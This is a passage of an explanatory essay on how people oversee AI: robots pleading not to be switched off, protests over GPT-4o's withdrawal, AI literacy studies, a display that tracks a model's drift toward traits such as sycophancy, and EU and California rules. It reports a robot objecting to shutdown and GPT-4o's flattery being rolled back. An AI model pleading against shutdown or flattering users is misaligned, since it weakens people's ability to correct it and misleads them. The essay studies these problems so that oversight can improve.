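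People hesitated longest when a robot that had behaved like a machine objected to being switched off. Horstmann and colleagues had not expected this. One explanation is that the plea conflicted with the view people had already formed of the robot, and they needed time to decide what they were dealing with. If so, this is among the few experiments in which a conflict between two views of one system affected an act of oversight. The evidence is indirect, because a pause does not show what someone was thinking, and a surprising plea might delay anyone. The finding also fits poorly with the 2007 result, in which the friendlier and cleverer robot caused the longer delay.

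Both experiments tested people's willingness to switch off a robot with almost no other factors involved. The robots had done nothing wrong, and leaving one on harmed nobody. People would presumably hesitate less if a robot were about to knock over a child. Participants also had nothing to lose by switching off a robot they had met a few minutes earlier, so the experiments are a poor guide to how people behave when they have relied on a system for a year.

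The withdrawal of GPT-4o was closer to that situation. In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, an older model with a warmer manner, from ChatGPT. Users protested immediately. Some complained that the new model disrupted their work or wrote more stiffly, and others said they had lost a friend. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, and users protested again.

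Those who refused to switch off Nao seem to have felt something like guilt, whereas many of GPT-4o's defenders were losing something they used or loved. The two can look alike from outside, because in both cases the person wants the system to stay on. They differ in what would satisfy her:

| What troubles the user | What would satisfy her |
|---|---|
| Guilt, because she thinks a shutdown harms the model | Keeping the model running, even if she could never use it again |
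| Losing a companion | Getting back the same manner and the same shared history |
| Losing a service | A replacement that does the work equally well |

Guilt, unlike loss, requires a user to believe, or half believe, that the model has interests of its own. People can miss a companion while regarding it as software, just as they miss a cancelled television series. The protesters mainly wanted access to GPT-4o, which suggests loss more than guilt, though people who felt guilty would have asked for the same thing. According to Roberts, some people who confide in chatbots wipe the chatbot's memory without feeling guilty. Bartneck told Popular Science that people hesitate particularly when a robot would lose its memory or personality. With a companion chatbot, that hesitation could come from guilt or loss, because the memory is largely about the user.

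Participants in the robot experiments could switch the robot off themselves, but GPT-4o's users could only object to OpenAI's decision to withdraw the model in August 2025. OpenAI partly reversed that decision when customers complained. Such complaints could matter for safety if the quality users want to keep is itself a fault. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI had rolled back an update to GPT-4o because it made the model too flattering. A user who experiences flattery as friendship may see no reason for such a change and be among the least willing to accept it.

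## What helps people oversee AI better?

Someone could help the woman with the chatbot by teaching her one accurate account of how it works, which would correct her belief that it looks up tax rules. They could instead help her find a suitable way to think of it for each task, such as treating it as a careless assistant when it drafts her emails, whatever she thinks it is the rest of the time.

The argument for a single accurate mental model is that it applies everywhere. *Determinants of LLM-assisted Decision-Making* (2024), a review, argues that people with an accurate mental model can recognize errors in an LLM's output, while those with an inaccurate one may rely on it too much or too little. If the woman knows that the chatbot composes its answers from learned patterns, she has a reason to suspect both an invented tax rule and an invented story about other couples. The machine video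 in Chen and colleagues' experiment taught something like this in under five minutes, and its viewers became more selective.

But an accurate general account, such as "it can be wrong about anything", doesn't tell a user with 40 emails to approve which ones to check. In the example with 100 answers, the user caught more errors only when she was sceptical about the less reliable half. A good frame for each task could direct her attention there. *Beyond Anthropomorphism* (2026), a paper on metaphors in interface design, proposes that a metaphor should show how a system is likely to fail and make the system's differences from people as obvious as its similarities. The metaphors "reference book" and "friend" both do badly by that standard.

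Viana and colleagues warn designers against enforcing a single view of what a language model is. Insisting that it is strictly a machine, or strictly an agent, may disrupt the "psychological scaffolding" that lets people tolerate its flaws. Many of their interviewees felt they had to keep using language models, so disrupting that scaffolding might leave them more frustrated with a tool they would still use.

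One objection is that people may be tolerating flaws they ought to act on, and much of the argument for this comes from the same paper. Viana and colleagues suggest that people forgive a system more easily when they see it as a person, and value it more after working to manage its faults. Combined with flattering replies from the system, these tendencies may deepen overreliance. For example, a student who excuses a third invented reference as an honest mistake is ignoring good evidence that the system may invent a fourth.

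The reply is convincing only where the frame affects checking, and P20's habit of thanking the chatbot may not affect it. A designer could leave such habits alone and protect the checks. Of the 36 students, 35 had set limits on what they used the models for, but they had to enforce these limits themselves. One of them, P35, normally refused to use AI for brainstorming but gave in once when stressed and out of time. Viana and colleagues propose that products hold users to limits the users have set in advance. The woman could decide on a quiet day that no email goes out without her approval, and the product would still ask for it on a busy day, whichever frame she was in.

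### Does knowing about AI help?

Three research projects on knowledge of AI seem to point in different directions. They are Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, which appeared in a journal in 2024; Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*; and Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*. They measured different kinds of knowledge and different outcomes:

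| | Measure of knowledge | Outcome | People with more knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | Quiz answers, experience with software, and exposure to news and talk about AI | Changing an answer after AI advice | Changed more often up to a point, then less often |
| Tully and colleagues | Mostly tests of factual knowledge | Willingness to use AI | Were usually less willing |
| Fernandes and colleagues | People's ratings of their own knowledge | Accuracy in judging their own score | Were less accurate |

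Horowitz and Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. An AI system or a human analyst then gave advice, and people could change their answer. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the higher rate in the middle as overconfidence among people who know a little about AI. However, they counted every change, whether the advice was right or wrong, so the results don't show who follows AI advice when it is wrong. Few people were at the top of the range, and only 25 answered both quiz questions correctly.

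Tully and colleagues found that people who knew less about AI were more willing to use it, even though they thought it was less capable and less ethical and feared it more. They suggest that AI seems magical to people who don't know how it works. Someone who doesn't know that software can judge a joke by matching patterns may think it has a sense of humour. For tasks that don't seem to need human qualities, people who knew more about AI were keener to use it. All 36 executives they surveyed at a European insurer had planned to aim AI products at customers who knew more about AI. These findings are about willingness to use AI, and someone keen to use it could still check it carefully.

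In the study by Fernandes and colleagues, 246 people used ChatGPT to answer 20 questions from the American law school admission test. They got 13.0 right on average but thought they had got 16.5. They also guessed that ChatGPT alone would have got nearly 18, but it averaged 13.7, so much of their overconfidence may have been about the AI. People who rated their own technical knowledge of AI more highly judged their scores less accurately, though this may partly be because some people generally think well of themselves. According to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, the published version covers two experiments with about 500 people, who could earn extra money for judging their performance accurately.

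All three results could be true of one person. A programmer who isn't awed by AI might use it less than non-programmers do, rarely change an answer on its advice, and still overestimate how well she did with its help. The results are correlations, so they don't show what effect teaching people to program would have.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), a follow-up to the aircraft study, suggests that the training that helps people reject wrong AI advice may not be about AI. It compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, who did the same task, with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. When the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets followed it an estimated 8% of the time, compared with 18% for the others. The cadets knew more about AI, but AI background did not significantly predict who followed wrong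 advice. They also got 77% correct in practice rounds, against a near-chance 52% for the others, but practice scores didn't explain the difference in following wrong advice either. Military training, motivation and the three years between the surveys remain possible explanations.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice equally often, in about 45% of trials. This figure is hard to interpret because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer, so there was nothing to reject. The 702 civilians each had five easy rounds, and about 45% of rounds came with AI advice. That makes roughly 1,580 rounds with advice, close to the 1,592 in the analysis.

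Studies of training give mixed results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a workshop improved how students managed their use of a language model in a science task. The students' ratings of their own AI skills barely changed and did not predict how well they did. But the physicians in Pakistan had taken a 20-hour course and still reasoned worse when ChatGPT's advice contained planted errors. A school or hospital that wants to know whether its training works should test people with planted errors, because a questionnaire about AI skills could miss both an improvement and a failure.

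### Wording, doubt and delay

Product designers can try to improve oversight without training users, for instance by making a chatbot sound less human. *Dehumanizing Machines* (Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues, 2025) collects ways of doing this from earlier research and from 350 people who rewrote chatbot replies. The methods include removing "I", avoiding verbs such as "think", and adding a statement that the system is an AI. One reply may need several changes. For example, "I totally get it! How does it make you feel?" contains a first-person pronoun, a claim to empathy and a personal question. Of 11 earlier papers that proposed such changes, only five tested whether the changes made the system seem less human, and such a test doesn't show whether users catch more mistakes.

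There is better evidence for showing users how uncertain a model is. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the wording matched the model's confidence. But a designer who removes every human-sounding phrase might also remove these statements of confidence. Some of the people who rewrote replies thought that "maybe", and even a bare "Confidence: 100%", made a system seem human, because it appeared to be reflecting on whether it was right.

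Another approach is to make people think before they see the AI's answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this with 199 people who had to choose healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to decide first and could then revise their choice, some had to wait for the AI's suggestion, and others saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than ordinary explanations did. However, people liked these designs less, and the benefits went mainly to those who enjoy effortful thinking.

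That experiment predates ChatGPT, and its AI recommended one option from a short list. The woman could write down a guess about the home office before reading the chatbot's answer, but drafting her own reply to a colleague first would defeat the purpose of handing it over. Optional checks are also limited because only some people use them, as Liao and Sundar found with their verification button.

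*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), an experiment with 704 people, tested feedback that encourages users to reflect on their own thinking. It reports that the feedback reduced how much people handed over to an AI assistant but did not significantly improve their ability to predict their score on a six-question test. People who used the AI without feedback underestimated their score by an average of 0.53 questions, compared with 0.60 for those who received feedback. As with the students in the workshop, people's behavior changed more than their self-knowledge. The change in behavior may be enough for oversight, provided people hand over less of the work that the AI gets wrong.

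### A display of the model's drift

A user's mental model of a chatbot may be right at the start of a conversation and wrong half an hour later, because the chatbot's behaviour can drift. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* describes a display that MIT Media Lab researchers built to reveal this drift in Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model. The display tracks six traits, such as how empathetic, toxic or sycophantic (flattering) the model is.

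The researchers had the model answer questions while instructed to show a trait, and again while instructed to show its opposite. The average difference between its internal states in the two cases gives a direction, *v*. In a live conversation, the program takes the model's internal state *a* just before each reply, and calculates

*s* = (*a* · *v*) / ‖*v*‖²

A high *s* means the internal state lies far along the direction linked to a trait such as flattery. The program then rescales the scores so that users can compare traits.

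In the experiment, 246 Americans each talked to two chatbots for ten minutes, one instructed to be a helpful assistant and the other a bold character willing to role-play. The order varied. Before each chat, participants read the chatbot's instructions and predicted its traits, and afterwards they rated the traits again. Nobody had a display in the first session. In the second, the researchers randomly assigned people to three groups:

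| Group | People | What they saw in the second session |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 81 | A list of the traits with definitions |
| Static display | 85 | A diagram of the scores at the start, which never changed |
| Dynamic display | 80 | A diagram that changed after every message, a history of the scores and an alert about the biggest change |

The study measured the typical gap between a person's ratings and the model's scores, both on a scale from −1 to 1. Talking to a chatbot did not narrow this gap. In the first session, the average gap between people's ratings and the model's scores at the start of the chat rose from 0.57 before the conversation to 0.63 after it for the assistant, and from 0.63 to 0.71 for the role-playing character.

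In the second session, people with either display had errors 0.36 standard deviations smaller than the control group's. If errors are roughly normally distributed, a random person with a display would do better than a random person without one about 60% of the time. Errors were 0.32 standard deviations smaller with the dynamic display than with the static one. The displays mainly helped people talking to the role-playing character. Only people in the control group became more confident that they could predict the model's behaviour.

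This is a rare randomized experiment on people's views of a changing system, but the researchers measured the accuracy of those views against the model's internal scores. One participant, P224, asked the role-playing chatbot for advice on making friends and thought it was "very kind and empathetic". The internal score for empathy was negative throughout, so the researchers counted this as a large error. They acknowledge, however, that the replies read as supportive, so P224 may have described the text correctly and the internal state wrongly. The researchers had checked that the scores rose and fell with the instructions they gave the model, but this doesn't establish that a kind-sounding reply with a low score is unkind.

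Nobody in the experiment had to find a false statement, reject advice or stop an action. A display like this could plausibly help the woman if the flattery score rose while she complained about her husband, since she would not expect a friend to flatter her. It would help little with her tax question, because none of the six traits concerns whether an answer is true.

### AI notices and what the law requires

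Legislators have mostly relied on simpler tools. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act, changing some duties and postponing others. California has a separate law on companion chatbots, SB 243, which it passed in 2025. The main provisions that bear on users' mental models and oversight are:

| Provision | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 4 | Providers, and organizations that use AI, must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy | 27 July 2026 in its revised form |
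| AI Act, Article 14 | Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively | 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I |
| AI Act, Article 50(1) | Providers must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious | 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 50(2) | Providers must mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
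| California, SB 243 | Operators must say that a companion chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could think it human, and must regularly remind users they know to be minors | 1 January 2026 |

The amendment delayed the duties for high-risk systems by 16 months for those in Annex III and 12 months for those in Annex I, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes. It did not delay the duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI, as COBALT's *Digital omnibus on AI* and AKOS point out.

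Article 4 of the EU AI Act previously required organizations to "ensure" staff AI literacy, according to a document from the Council of the EU. Organizations must now support it, but the law doesn't require a specific level, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. KI-Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) welcomes the change as pragmatic and notes that employers need not guarantee that every individual reaches a given standard. The weaker wording may make little difference, because measures of literacy have predicted good oversight poorly. A duty to test whether staff notice an AI's errors would be more demanding than either version.

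An AI notice corrects only the belief that a human is replying. It could help the few people in the Searchlight survey who believed this, but not P20, who already knew otherwise. The notice also leaves out whether an answer came from a search, how often such answers are wrong, and who keeps the conversation.

Reminders are harder to judge because they are aimed at people who may already be attached to a chatbot. SB 243 requires that minors by default get a reminder at least every three hours during a continuing conversation, telling them to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. Supporters can argue that a user absorbed in a friendship with a chatbot may lose sight of the fact that it isn't human. In 2026, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued that such reminders could backfire. Someone who turns to a chatbot because she is isolated may feel more alone when it keeps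 telling her it isn't human.

There is little direct evidence on either side. *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising* (Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 ethical studies of human-like chatbots and found limited empirical work connecting effects on users to specific advice for designers or regulators. To settle the question, researchers would have to randomly assign regular users of a companion app to different reminders and measure their loneliness and distress, as well as their time in the app, over months.

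Some people confide in a chatbot because they think a machine can't judge them, so reminding a teenager "This is not a human" might also encourage her to say more. If the aim is to protect her privacy, "The company keeps this conversation" would be a more relevant reminder.

### Can people do what the law requires?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and identified two problems. People are often unable to perform the oversight that the policies require. The policies also make it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms, because a human reviewer creates a false sense of security and can take the blame when something goes wrong.

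The first objection applies to Article 14, which requires providers to enable overseers to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on a system. Research on automation bias gives little reason to think that awareness is enough. The second objection resembles the worry of the German physician who expected to remain responsible for whatever an AI agent did. The Act also requires organizations to give overseers of high-risk systems the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These requirements address more of what overseers need to override a system than a warning would, but an organization could formally comply and still give staff only two minutes for each case.

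The evidence suggests that people oversee AI better in some settings than in others. The West Point cadets seldom followed wrong advice, and participants in Shaw and Nave's experiments rejected more wrong advice when they received payment and feedback. Green's proposal allows for such differences by requiring a public agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that its planned form of oversight works, before adopting it. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's case and decide whether to approve it.

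An agency would need to count both the errors its reviewers miss and the correct decisions they wrongly reverse. Suppose a system decides 10,000 benefits claims and gets 500 (5%) wrong. Caseworkers who review every decision catch 30% of the errors and so correct 150. If they also wrongly overturn 2% of the 9,500 correct decisions, they add 190 errors, and the total rises from 500 to 540. The agency would have complied with a rule requiring human review, but claimants would have been better off without the review. The agency could find this out in advance by mixing claims with known answers into the caseworkers' ordinary work.
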